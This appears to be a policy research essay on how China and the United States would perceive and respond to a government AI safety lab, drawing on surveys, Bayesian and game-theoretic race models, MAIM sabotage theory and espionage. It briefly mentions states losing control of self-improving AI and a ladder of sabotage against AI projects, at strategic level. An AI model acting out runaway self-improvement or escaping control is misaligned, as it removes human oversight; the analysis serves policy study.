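Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) tested it with real peace plans in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*. Israeli Jews gave a plan written by Israel a lower rating when they believed it was Palestinian. Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. Jewish hawks and Arabs thought a proposal from Israel's dovish government was bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not.

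Some of this discounting is reasonable, since an opponent's enthusiasm for a deal is a clue about whom it favors. But the text was the same whichever name was on it, so readers who could judge it on its merits didn't need that clue. A government lab's offers would face the same bias. A published safety method has a better chance of being accepted because Chinese engineers could test it themselves, although hawks in Beijing might still ask why the Americans were giving it away. An offer to let foreign scientists visit would be easier to dismiss as a trick to gain access to China's labs in return.

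### Views of the AI race

Recent surveys give some idea of the beliefs that would shape how Americans interpret news of a lab. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed American adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, and found that 36 percent thought China was more advanced in developing AI, while 12 percent thought the United States was (Seth and Quaggin, *More Americans think China world leader AI new survey reveals*). Another 18 percent thought the two were level, and a third were unsure. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people who knew more about AI applications cared more about American leadership in AI, even after controlling for sex, education and age. In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans by the advocacy group American Compass, the share who called China a rival or adversary was 42 points higher than the share who called it an ally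 or potential partner.

An American public that thinks it is behind in AI and that being ahead is crucial would probably welcome an American lab as a way to catch up and see a Chinese one as a way for China to extend its lead, whether or not the lab studies safety. But opinions about who is winning do not show what Americans believe China wants AI for.

Chinese opinion of the United States has hardened for reasons broader than AI. China Pulse's *Threat and Opportunity* (2026) reports that 61 percent of the Chinese public saw the United States as a national security threat in July and August 2025, and 73 percent did between October 2025 and January 2026. They most often linked the threat to Taiwan (83 percent) and to international economics and trade (80 percent). Many Chinese citizens reading about an American lab would therefore already be suspicious of the United States because of other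 disputes.

Public opinion can also limit how calmly a government responds. In 2015, according to the University of Hong Kong page, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston ran a survey experiment in China on how a leader might justify backing down in a territorial dispute. Respondents approved more of a leader who cited the harm conflict would do to China's development, or who accepted United Nations mediation, than of one who simply conceded. They approved less of a leader who backed down in the face of American military threats, especially if they were nationalists. If the same holds for AI, a Chinese leader could more easily decline to match an American lab that Washington had not presented as a challenge to China.

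### Whether officials judge differently

The decision to accelerate would rest with officials, who have intelligence services, staff and more time than someone filling in a questionnaire. Many studies have tested whether officials respond differently from ordinary people in experiments, and the best-known finding is that the gap is small. In a 2022 study, Kertzer collected 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and ordinary people. After he corrected for the number of comparisons, the effect differed significantly between the two groups in only 19 treatments, about 12 percent.

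Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the 12 percent figure but found that most of the treatments had no detectable effect on either group, which makes the groups look alike. When they set aside placebos and pooled similar treatments, only 28 significantly affected the public, and elites reacted differently to 12 of those. Thirty significantly affected elites, and the public reacted differently to 19 of those. These subsets are small, and selecting treatments for their large effects on one group tends to exaggerate the difference between the groups. Still, the 12 percent figure is weak evidence that officials would react to a safety lab as the public does.

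Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, offer the best comparison because they asked about a program whose purpose is disputed, China's Belt and Road Initiative, which builds ports, railways and pipelines abroad. China calls it economic development, while many American analysts suspect China of using it to gain military access and political influence. In December 2022, Lin and Ralston surveyed 1,931 members of the American public and 1,270 foreign policy experts. The experts included think-tank researchers, academics and 255 policymakers who had worked at assistant-director level or above under George W. Bush, Obama or Trump.

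On a scale from 0 to 6, the policymakers rated the initiative 0.82 to 1.07 points more threatening than the other groups did. The survey cannot show whether government work makes people more suspicious or attracts people who already are. The partisan gap was about as large, with Republican policymakers rating the initiative 1.05 points more threatening than Democratic ones did. Among think-tank researchers, self-described security experts were about half a point more worried than their colleagues, while experts on East Asia were 0.3 to 0.4 points less worried. Washington's view of a Chinese safety lab could therefore depend on whether it asked its China specialists or its defense specialists.

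Lin and Ralston then tested reassurance. Everyone read that China's foreign minister had called concerns about the initiative overstated, and most respondents also saw one of three randomly assigned reasons. The first was that China was waiving and restructuring African debts, which costs it money. The second was that the program benefited everyone and could include the United States. The third was that China was only doing what America did and deserved fair treatment.

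Debt relief lowered the think-tank researchers' threat rating by 0.5 points. The offer of mutual gains lowered the rating by about half a point among Republican, security and East Asia experts, groups that otherwise disagreed. Nothing reassured the policymakers, but with only 255 of them, or about 64 for each of the four versions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest calming effect. The appeal to fairness raised threat ratings among policymakers and the public by about 0.23 points. This result is more worrying for a safety lab, because Beijing might make Americans feel more threatened if it defended its lab by pointing out that they had one too.

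The participants in these experiments also answered alone, whereas governments decide in groups. Kertzer and three colleagues ran three large group experiments in 2022 on reactive devaluation and two other biases that favor hawkish choices. Groups were just as biased as individuals, and neither a clear hierarchy nor a more diverse membership reduced the bias much. In a 2025 experiment, Carly Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less when given new information. If this holds for AI, a rival ministry's first assessment of the lab would be hard to change, so the government building the lab would have more reason to explain the project before the first training run than after it.

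Better information might still correct some errors, including the belief in a single master plan. An intelligence service could learn who gives the lab its orders and who receives its models, which no survey respondent could find out. But people with access to secrets can trust their own judgment too much. Lin and Ralston cite the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman's research on national security officials, which found that statements the officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 58 percent of the time.

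An official's advisers also matter. Kertzer and three other researchers analyzed 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents made more confrontational choices as hawks came to dominate the discussion, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own views.

Power may also distort judgment. *The Damocles Delusion* reports experiments in China and the United States in which people assigned to lead a powerful state saw a neighbor's weapons program as more threatening than people assigned to lead a weaker one did. In American Cold War documents, too, expressions of American power went along with greater fear of the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. A leading state can wait longer for evidence about a rival's lab, but its leaders may be too alarmed to do so.

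## Formal models of suspicion and racing

In the experiments, what people already thought of the other country shaped how they read its actions. A short calculation shows that the same can happen to a rival that reasons without bias. The numbers in the calculation are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that analysts in Beijing think it 30 percent likely that a new American safety lab is a disguised AGI program. This starting estimate is their prior. They then detect a very large training run. A disguised program would almost certainly carry out such a run, say with probability 0.95, but a sincere lab that needs frontier models to study would probably do so too, say with probability 0.90. Bayes' rule gives the new level of suspicion. It divides the chance that the lab is disguised and makes the run by the total chance of a run:

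0.30 × 0.95 ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 ÷ 0.915 ≈ 0.31

The run has changed the analysts' suspicion by one percentage point. They then learn that the lab keeps nearly all its results secret. They would expect this with probability 0.9 from a disguised program and 0.5 from a sincere lab, which also has weights and dangerous findings to protect. By the same calculation, their suspicion rises from 31 to 45 percent.

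Suppose accelerating lowers China's payoff by 20 units. If the lab is a disguised AGI program and China does nothing, China loses 100 units. Accelerating averts that loss half the time, so its expected benefit is 50 units multiplied by the probability that the lab is such a program. Accelerating is better than doing nothing when that probability exceeds 40 percent.

| What the rival has seen | Suspicion from a prior of 30% | Suspicion from a prior of 50% |
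|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30%: carries on | 50%: accelerates |
| The large run | 31%: carries on | 51%: accelerates |
| The run and the secrecy | 45%: accelerates | 66%: accelerates |

A rival that starts out 50 percent sure the lab is a disguised program is past the threshold for accelerating before the run begins, so the lab's announcement would have been enough. With these numbers, the run alone changes the decision only for a rival whose prior was between about 39 and 40 percent. The run and secrecy together change it for rivals that started as low as 26 percent. A government that wants to avoid setting off a race therefore has less to fear from the size of its run than from its earlier reputation and from any sign that is much more common in disguised programs than in sincere labs.

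Such signs can also reduce suspicion. If a sincere lab would regularly publish usable safety methods with probability 0.8 and a disguised one with probability 0.4, seeing those publications would lower the analysts' estimate that the lab is disguised from 45 percent back down to 29 percent, and they would carry on as before. But most features that are easy to observe from abroad would look much alike in both kinds of lab.

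Higher stakes can outweigh all of this evidence. If Beijing thought a disguised program would do it 200 units of harm instead of 100, it would accelerate at any suspicion above 20 percent, and the rival with the 30 percent prior would start at once. The calculation also assumes that the run and the secrecy are independent pieces of evidence, and that the Americans do not respond to China.

### Spirals without mistakes

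Game theory models decisions whose results depend on what others decide, so it accounts for the other side's response. Jervis thought that spirals came in good part from error, because leaders forget that their own arms frighten people. The political scientist Andrew Kydd found in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) that rational states can fall into a spiral even when they know others may fear them.

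His model has two states. Each is either greedy or wants only security, and neither knows which the other is. Each gathers imperfect intelligence that leaves it either trusting or fearful, and neither knows how fearful the other has become. They can build arms in the first round, then choose only whether to attack in the second. The model includes a first-strike advantage because two security seekers would otherwise have no reason to fight.

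In the equilibrium that produces a spiral, greedy states and fearful security seekers build arms, while trusting security seekers hold back. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its strategy alone.) A state that sees its rival arming knows that fear may be the reason, but it still becomes more suspicious because ruling out a trusting security seeker makes greed more likely. Suppose that 30 percent of states are greedy, 35 percent are fearful and 35 percent are trusting. A state that builds is then greedy with probability 30 ÷ 65, or 46 percent. If all security seekers were fearful, every state would build, and building would not be evidence of a state's motives.

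A safety lab's training run is more like this last case than like a battleship. A sincere lab trains large models whether or not its government fears anyone, because it studies them. The spiral would more likely start with Beijing's response. If Beijing accelerated out of fear, officials in Washington could not tell whether it was greedy or afraid, and would be right to consider greed more likely than before. They might then press the lab to help the United States win, and the once sincere lab would become the program Beijing had suspected.

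Security seekers can sometimes stop this by holding back. Kydd found that weak states, and states to which arms races and war would do the most harm, are the most likely to do so to show good intentions. That is discouraging for an American lab, since the United States is strong and can afford a race. Kydd also points out that an aggressive state would be willing to make a concession with no military value, so a persuasive one carries a moderate risk. Words alone can backfire. The German kaiser told a British newspaper in a 1907 interview that his navy was meant for use against Japan, a claim so implausible that it worsened relations with Britain.

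Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) gives the general condition for reassurance to work, which is that trustworthy states must be willing to take more risk for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Yoder and Haynes's *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020) gives a later version of his game with simple payoffs. If both states cooperate, a benign state gets 2 and a hostile state gets 1. If both defect, they get nothing. If only one cooperates, it loses 1, while the defector gains 1 if it is benign and 2 if it is hostile. Only hostile states therefore prefer exploiting a cooperator to mutual cooperation. The game has two rounds, and the first is a trial whose payoffs are some multiple of those in the second.

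If the trial is too small, a hostile state will cooperate to win trust and cheat later, but if it is too large, a benign state will not dare to cooperate. With these payoffs, cooperating in the trial reveals that a state is benign when the trial's size, as a multiple of the main round's, is between 2*t* and 2*t* ÷ (1 − 2*t*), where *t* is the probability, below one half, that each state assigns to the other being benign. When *t* is one third, the trial can be anywhere from two thirds of the size of the main round to twice its size. When *t* is one tenth, it has to be between 20 and 25 percent of the size of the main round.

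In Kydd's model, a suitable first step exists however low trust is. But the range of suitable steps becomes very narrow when trust is low, and no government can measure its rival's trust or the value of a concession that precisely. For a safety lab, publishing a paper of no commercial or military use would be too small a step, and giving up frontier runs altogether would be too large, since the lab would lose its purpose. A one-year cap on the size of its runs, with power meters that foreign inspectors could read, might fall within the range. Under such a cap, a program racing for AGI would lose its lead, while a safety lab would lose part of its work. Hammond's lab, which he wanted to be far ahead of industry, would lose much more than one that only studied models at the level companies have already reached.

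Yoder and Haynes tested the game on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates at Purdue University. Signals worked roughly as Kydd expected. Benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves when the trial stakes were lowest, and nearly 85 percent when they were highest. Benign pairs cooperated most often after middling stakes, though they cooperated much less than the theory predicts. At the lowest level of trust, they ended in conflict 60 to 80 percent of the time even with middling stakes. Students playing for a dollar a round differ from ministers, but the experiment gave the theory favorable conditions, and conditions at a real lab would be less favorable.

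*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay 2013) reaches a bleaker result by changing what states are unsure about. In its model, two states can each be certain that the other wants only security, but each has a slightly imprecise estimate of whether military technology favors offense, which would make exploiting the other side worthwhile. A state whose estimate barely favors cooperation defects because it worries that the other's estimate favors exploitation. A state with a slightly safer estimate anticipates this and defects too, and the argument repeats until no estimate is safe enough for cooperation. The result requires that defecting not be too risky, which in the paper's simplest examples means that a state loses more by cooperating with a defector than by needlessly defecting against a cooperator.

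American and Chinese experts have only imprecise evidence about whether the first state to reach AGI would dominate the others. Assurances would not help much. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, talk makes no difference when only one side can speak, and under some conditions it also fails when both can. This would apply to a speech in Washington about the lab's peaceful purpose.

### What the race models add

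These models treat arming as a single decision to build or not. Models of technology races also let each competitor choose how many precautions to give up for speed, which is the choice that matters most for AI safety. In the best known, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random from a range that starts at zero, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's AI works, so at full enmity losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

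Surprisingly, the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams are at full enmity and capability ranges from 0 to 2, so that dropping every precaution can make up for a capability gap of 1. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the model's risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33 percent, and if both know everything, it is 42 percent. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, and a weak team wins only when its opponent is weak too. When everything is public, any two teams that are close in capability cut corners, however strong they are, and close races are more common than races between two weak teams. At low enmity, though, public information can be safer than private information.

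Suppose one of the two teams in this race is a safety lab that always takes full precautions, and the other knows this and knows the lab's capability. The rival then has to cut its own precautions only when it is behind, and only by as much as it is behind. With the same numbers, the risk falls from 42 to 17 percent, but the lab wins only one race in eight. A rival might reasonably doubt that a great power would fund a national lab on those terms. The reduction in risk depends entirely on the rival believing that the lab will keep its precautions, because a rival that expected the lab to drop them when the race got close would have to plan for the 42 percent version.

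The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. Two states still choose between safety and speed, but a lead only improves the odds of winning, and how much depends on how "decisive" the race is. At a decisiveness of 1, a lead of half a unit gives a 62 percent chance of winning. At 10, it gives more than 99 percent. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety improves the odds of winning by more.

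Luck also changes the effect of information. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close cut their precautions sharply. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge below a decisiveness of about 6 and riskier above it. So whether a safety lab should reveal its models' capabilities depends on how close the race is and how much a small lead is worth. Openness should calm the laggard if the leader is well ahead and breakthroughs remain largely a matter of luck, but it could increase the risk near the end of a close race.

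Cold War missiles and satellites illustrate how both unproven boasts and public proof of progress can push a rival to race. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", perhaps hoping that the Americans would give up. The US Air Force already believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built fast. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 was public proof of a close race, and Washington revived a satellite program it had neglected. A lab that hinted at breakthroughs without showing them could provoke a reaction like the one to Khrushchev's boast, and one that published impressive test scores could provoke a reaction like the one to Sputnik.

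One extension of the model, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, fits Hammond's lab closely because it lets the loser's tests cause disasters as well as the winner's. Both states then take less care, since each bears the full burden of its own precautions while part of the danger comes from the other side. A lab that trained dangerous models to study them, and never released any, would add to this shared risk even if it had no wish to win. However, the model fixes each state's resources in advance, so a rival can respond to the lab by cutting safety checks but not by buying more chips, though buying chips is at least as likely a response.

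*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race between two countries that each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. Exactly one country will build AGI, and it gets a payoff *A* while the other gets a smaller payoff *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other has a lower probability, *x*, of winning. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

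The type of game the countries face depends on whether the gain from accelerating, (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*), is larger than the shared cost *c*. If it is larger, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.2, the gain is 24, so a shared cost of 10 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 40 produces a coordination game.

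Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same facts, so they have no place for a lab whose purpose is in doubt. Adding one is simple. Treat a sincere lab as a country that keeps to the normal pace, and a disguised program as one that has already accelerated. With a shared cost of 40, the rival's payoffs are:

| | The lab is sincere | The lab is a disguised AGI program |
|---|---|---|
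| **Rival keeps to the normal pace** | 60 | −4 |
| **Rival accelerates** | 44 | 20 |

The rival should accelerate if it thinks the lab is more than 40 percent likely to be disguised, which happens to be the same threshold as in the first example. Below that, it prefers restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma version, with a shared loss of 10, it accelerates even if it is certain that the lab is sincere, so reassurance about the lab's purpose cannot stop it.

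The expected timing of AGI also matters. In a second version of the game, the countries choose a pace each round, and AGI arrives in each round with some probability. Until it arrives, they earn ordinary returns on their AI. Even when the shared cost is only 10, restraint is stable if two careful countries each earn enough more per round than a lone accelerator would. About 1.6 units more is enough if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, but they need 14 if the chance is 50 percent. Careful countries probably would not earn more at all, since faster development usually brings better products sooner. Still, the comparison suggests that rival states are less likely to react calmly to a lab founded when people think AGI is near than to the same lab founded ten years earlier.

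### When the lab's findings slow the race

The shared cost of reckless development is the one quantity in these models that a safety lab exists to measure. Suppose the lab shows that current methods cannot control the next generation of AI models, and Beijing raises its estimate of that cost from 40 to 60. Beijing would then accelerate only if it were at least 60 percent sure the lab was a disguised program, up from 40 percent. If it were 45 percent sure, it would have accelerated before the finding but would now hold back, even though it trusted the Americans no more than before.

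Recent theory gives some support to the most hopeful argument for the lab, that rivals may hold back out of self-interest. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms and think the model may also fit the United States and China. Each firm can develop at any speed from a complete pause to a full race. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a racing firm. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it becomes more likely the further ahead the firm goes. Of the two equilibria they study, racing and restraint, only racing is possible when the risk is low, both are possible when it is moderate, and only restraint is possible when it is high, even though each firm cares only about its own profits.

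In this model, a working safety lab could push a rival toward restraint by showing that the risk is high and by speeding up safety research. But in the middle range the firms can still end up racing, and if risk rises steadily, this remains possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as development. Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden work offsets some of the benefit. If a firm's internal progress becomes visible only after a delay, the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it has more incentive to break an understanding. An air-gapped lab with secret models would lengthen that delay, even while its findings gave rivals a reason for patience.

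*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about danger. If a catastrophe would harm a country equally whether or not it had raced, waiting gives it no protection, so it may as well try to win. In this model, greater risk even widens the "suicide region", the paper's term for conditions in which rational players race although they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had built anything.

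The disagreement comes down to whether a rival's own restraint lowers the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can make a disaster less likely by pausing. In the RAND table, a country facing a sincere lab can avoid the shared cost by keeping to the normal pace, but one facing a disguised program bears that cost either way, so its size doesn't affect the country's choice. Evidence of danger therefore slows a rival that thinks the lab is probably sincere, but does little to slow one that is sure it is not. Such evidence can help a government gain time if its rivals already trust it somewhat, but it is a poor substitute for that trust.

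A rival also has to believe the findings. The models treat the level of danger as common knowledge, but a Chinese official who reads that an American lab has found frontier AI too dangerous to build could reasonably suspect an attempt to make China stop. Findings that Chinese engineers could test themselves would raise less suspicion.

If the lab found a cheap way to control advanced models and Beijing lowered its estimate of the shared cost from 40 to 20, the rival in the RAND game would accelerate even if it were certain that the lab was sincere. If the method worked, that race would be less dangerous than the one it replaced. A trailing rival might still be careful about using what it built. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of risky technology races, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

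A lab might do better to trade what it learns. *The IAEA Solution* describes an arrangement in which a leading country shares some of its technical discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. Both countries keep the bargain out of self-interest, so it needs no outside enforcer. A safety lab would have discoveries to offer, but its government would have to be willing to give a rival something valuable. All these models also leave out sabotage, which worries strategists because a rival that feared the lab enough might try it instead of racing to get ahead.

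## What strategists and war games say a suspicious rival would do

A government that suspected a foreign safety lab of hiding an AGI program could speed up its own AI work, spy on the lab, sabotage it, negotiate over it, ignore it or copy its safety research. Strategists have argued most about sabotage since Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

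### Sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that any great power would threaten to disrupt a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. If each side can do this to the other, neither can safely make a bid for superintelligence. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of threats that escalates from cyberattacks through tampering with models to the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains. States have sabotaged nuclear programs before, as the Allies did to Germany's in the Second World War and the United States and Israel did to Iran's with cyberattacks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that frontier AI is vulnerable too, because its data centers are too big and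 give off too much heat to hide underground easily, security at most companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Under this theory, a declared safety purpose would do little to protect a lab. Hendrycks and Khoja write that an American promise to use superintelligence only peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. They would tie the threat of sabotage to the "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development entirely by themselves. They fear that this might give a state a runaway lead, and that the state would lose control of the result, which would give even its allies good reason to worry.

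A safety lab could in principle avoid crossing that line, since its staff can study large models without letting the models design their successors. But many safety researchers want to automate safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that OpenAI once planned to build a human-level automated alignment researcher, and that Google DeepMind also hopes future AI will improve human oversight or even replace it. A foreign intelligence service that detected thousands of AI agents doing research at a government site could hardly tell whether the agents were working out how to control the next model or how to build it, and they might well be doing both.

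Rivals would also find the lab's protections suspicious. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI projects against sabotage in ways that look like escalation. If a state does so anyway and dismisses demands for transparency, they think its rivals will have ample proof of hostile intentions. Hammond's air-gapped and partly secret lab could fit that description. An air gap also makes the mildest kinds of sabotage much harder, so a rival determined to stop the lab would have to consider more violent ones.

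Critics have attacked almost every step of the theory. According to Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a state that gave up its program under threat would lose about as much as a state whose program was sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope to escape sabotage. They also worry that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls the basic threat not credible because neither China nor the United States could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and his colleague Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart.

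Other objections concern what rivals can see and how fast they can act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that nations will struggle to observe one another's progress reliably. David Abecassis thinks a recursion could be over within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would more likely take months to years, and that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any superintelligence race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that threats are useful even when they do not stop a program, because a state that expects sabotage will spend money on protection and avoid the riskiest methods.

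That defense of MAIM is fair, but it would not reassure the director of a safety lab. Rivals who cannot see inside a harmless lab might attack it, and threats that deter states from automated AI research would also deter safety researchers from it.

Covert sabotage would also make accidents harder to interpret. In *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection on AI development, use and governance in China and the United States, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that governments find it increasingly hard to tell a technical failure in an AI system from a deliberate attack. A lab that trains badly behaved models on purpose would have many failures of its own making. If its government suspected China of tampering with the lab, security officers would have to investigate each failure as a possible attack.

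### Spying

A rival would almost certainly spy on the lab, whatever else it did. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies need little reason to watch a rival's AI development, since watching rivals is their job even when the stakes are low.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against an American race to superintelligence, largely by considering whether Chinese spies would succeed. They accept the racers' assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that states are rational and understand this. If espionage works, China can steal the research or the weights and keep pace, so the American lead disappears. If espionage fails, China faces a threat to its survival that it cannot match, and may attack American data centers or chip factories before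 the project is complete. Better security would therefore protect the lead but also make war more likely.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out of this trap and reject them all. China might not yet understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have nobody to race. Washington might hide its progress, but energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activities would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

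A safety charter changes nothing in this argument as it stands, because China's fear depends on what the project could produce. But the trap is much weaker for a sincere safety lab. A racing project fails if spies copy its work, whereas a safety lab could lose most of its secrets and still do its job. The safety lab's government might even welcome a spy's report that the staff really were studying deception. The lab would still need to protect its weights, because anyone who stole them would get a frontier model for very little money. It could guard them closely and be relaxed about nearly everything else, including its budget, staff list and plans for the next year, which a lab with top secret sites could not do.

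Tight security has other drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman note that air gaps and intense surveillance might deter talented researchers, and that putting all the work in one place makes it easier to destroy in a single attack.

American strategists would treat a Chinese lab in much the same way. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, advises the US government to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. It also recommends a war game in which officials would work out when and how Washington might step in to keep Beijing from building AGI. These recommendations would give a Chinese lab director a good argument for more secrecy, whatever the lab's purpose.

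### How much faster China could go

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, say the case for it rests partly on the belief that another state is already racing or is likely to start. A Chinese planner who already expected the winner to dominate would need little more evidence that the United States was racing or likely to start, and would get some if the American government trained frontier models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing also makes an opponent more likely to race.

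In the Tsinghua collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University describes this pattern in military AI. Each country fears falling behind, sees the other's new deployments as pressure, and invests as much or more to catch up. But he doesn't consider it a security dilemma, because each side is dissatisfied with the status quo and hopes new technology will change it in its own favor. If Qi is right and the same motives drive frontier AI, proof that an American lab was harmless would remove only one of Beijing's reasons for going faster.

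China may also be unable to go much faster. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, while Chinese companies are short of both capital and large-scale compute. Lin Junyang, speaking as technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. If China already uses every advanced chip it can get, it cannot respond to a foreign lab by using more.

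Reaching AGI first also does not seem to be Beijing's main goal. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan of Brookings says that Chinese policymakers and companies care more about efficient models, wide adoption and putting AI into physical products such as robots. In the Tsinghua collection, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai similarly contrasts an American "model-centered" path, which concentrates resources on ever more capable models, with a Chinese path that treats general AI as infrastructure for the whole economy. He notes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly mention AGI. He thinks the Chinese path is steadier but may be harder to coordinate, and that nobody can be sure how quickly it will produce breakthroughs.

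Beijing would want Americans to believe this, and the collection came out a month after the two countries' leaders agreed to hold government talks on AI. But Stokes reaches a similar conclusion from Washington. He finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be.

The counterargument is that a state can redirect the chips it already has. Lu's account gives this some support, since he describes a government that coordinates computing networks, data and the places where companies try out AI. Suppose that ten Chinese companies each use 2 percent of the country's AI chips for their largest training run. If the state pooled those chips, one project could train a model with ten times the compute of any of those runs, without any new chips. That would make up for a tenfold disadvantage, but if the disadvantage were a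 hundredfold, the Chinese project would still have only a tenth of its American rival's compute.

Pooling chips would be difficult because they sit in different data centers and are often of different makes, while a single run works best on matching chips in one place. The government would also be replacing several competing companies with one bet on a single design. Pooling would increase computing power only once, and after that the supply of chips would limit the national project again. Beijing could spend more on chip factories, but it is already aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency, and new factories take years to build.

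A rival without spare chips can still speed up by cutting safety tests, which take time, staff and some compute. This is one of the few quick options for a country in China's position, so the chip shortage limits how much China could accelerate but makes skipping tests relatively more attractive. The United States has far more room to speed up in response to a Chinese lab, although companies own most of the chips and Washington would have to pay or persuade them.

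### Government labs and private ones

Judging by some of the figures, Chinese leaders might take little notice of an American safety lab. Those who worry about American superintelligence already have reason to worry about Google, and a lab that cost $10 billion a year would spend about 1.5 percent of what those four companies plan to spend in 2026.

Private ownership probably does not reassure rivals much. Katzke and Futerman point out that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In Lu's account, the American government supplies strategy, research funding and safety regulation while a few large companies do the technical work. An analyst who already sees the companies as part of a national strategy would learn little from the government opening its own lab.

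On the other hand, a state that owns the weights needs nobody's permission to use them. A company can refuse a military contract, or at least argue over its terms, and its foreign customers give it a reason for restraint. A state lab removes these obstacles, so rivals could find the same capability more threatening even if the lab added nothing to the American lead. They might also take the lab as a sign that Washington now considers frontier AI too important to leave to business.

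A rival's response would depend largely on whether the lab worked alongside the AI companies or took over from them. A lab that trained models no better than Google's would change little. Hammond's plan would confine the riskiest training runs to government data centers, so control of the most advanced American AI would pass from several competing firms to the state. A foreign government would have good reason to treat that as a national program.

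### Copying, negotiating and ignoring

Copying the lab's safety research would be the easiest response for a country short of chips, since testing a model takes far less compute than training one. Xiao makes the best case for sharing such work. She says that Chinese and American experts in unofficial dialogues often have very similar worries about where AI is going, and that neither country wants AI to help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. She proposes joint discussions of evaluation and safety testing. Her argument depends on leaders sharing the experts' worries, and copying would help only if methods developed on American models also work on Chinese ones.

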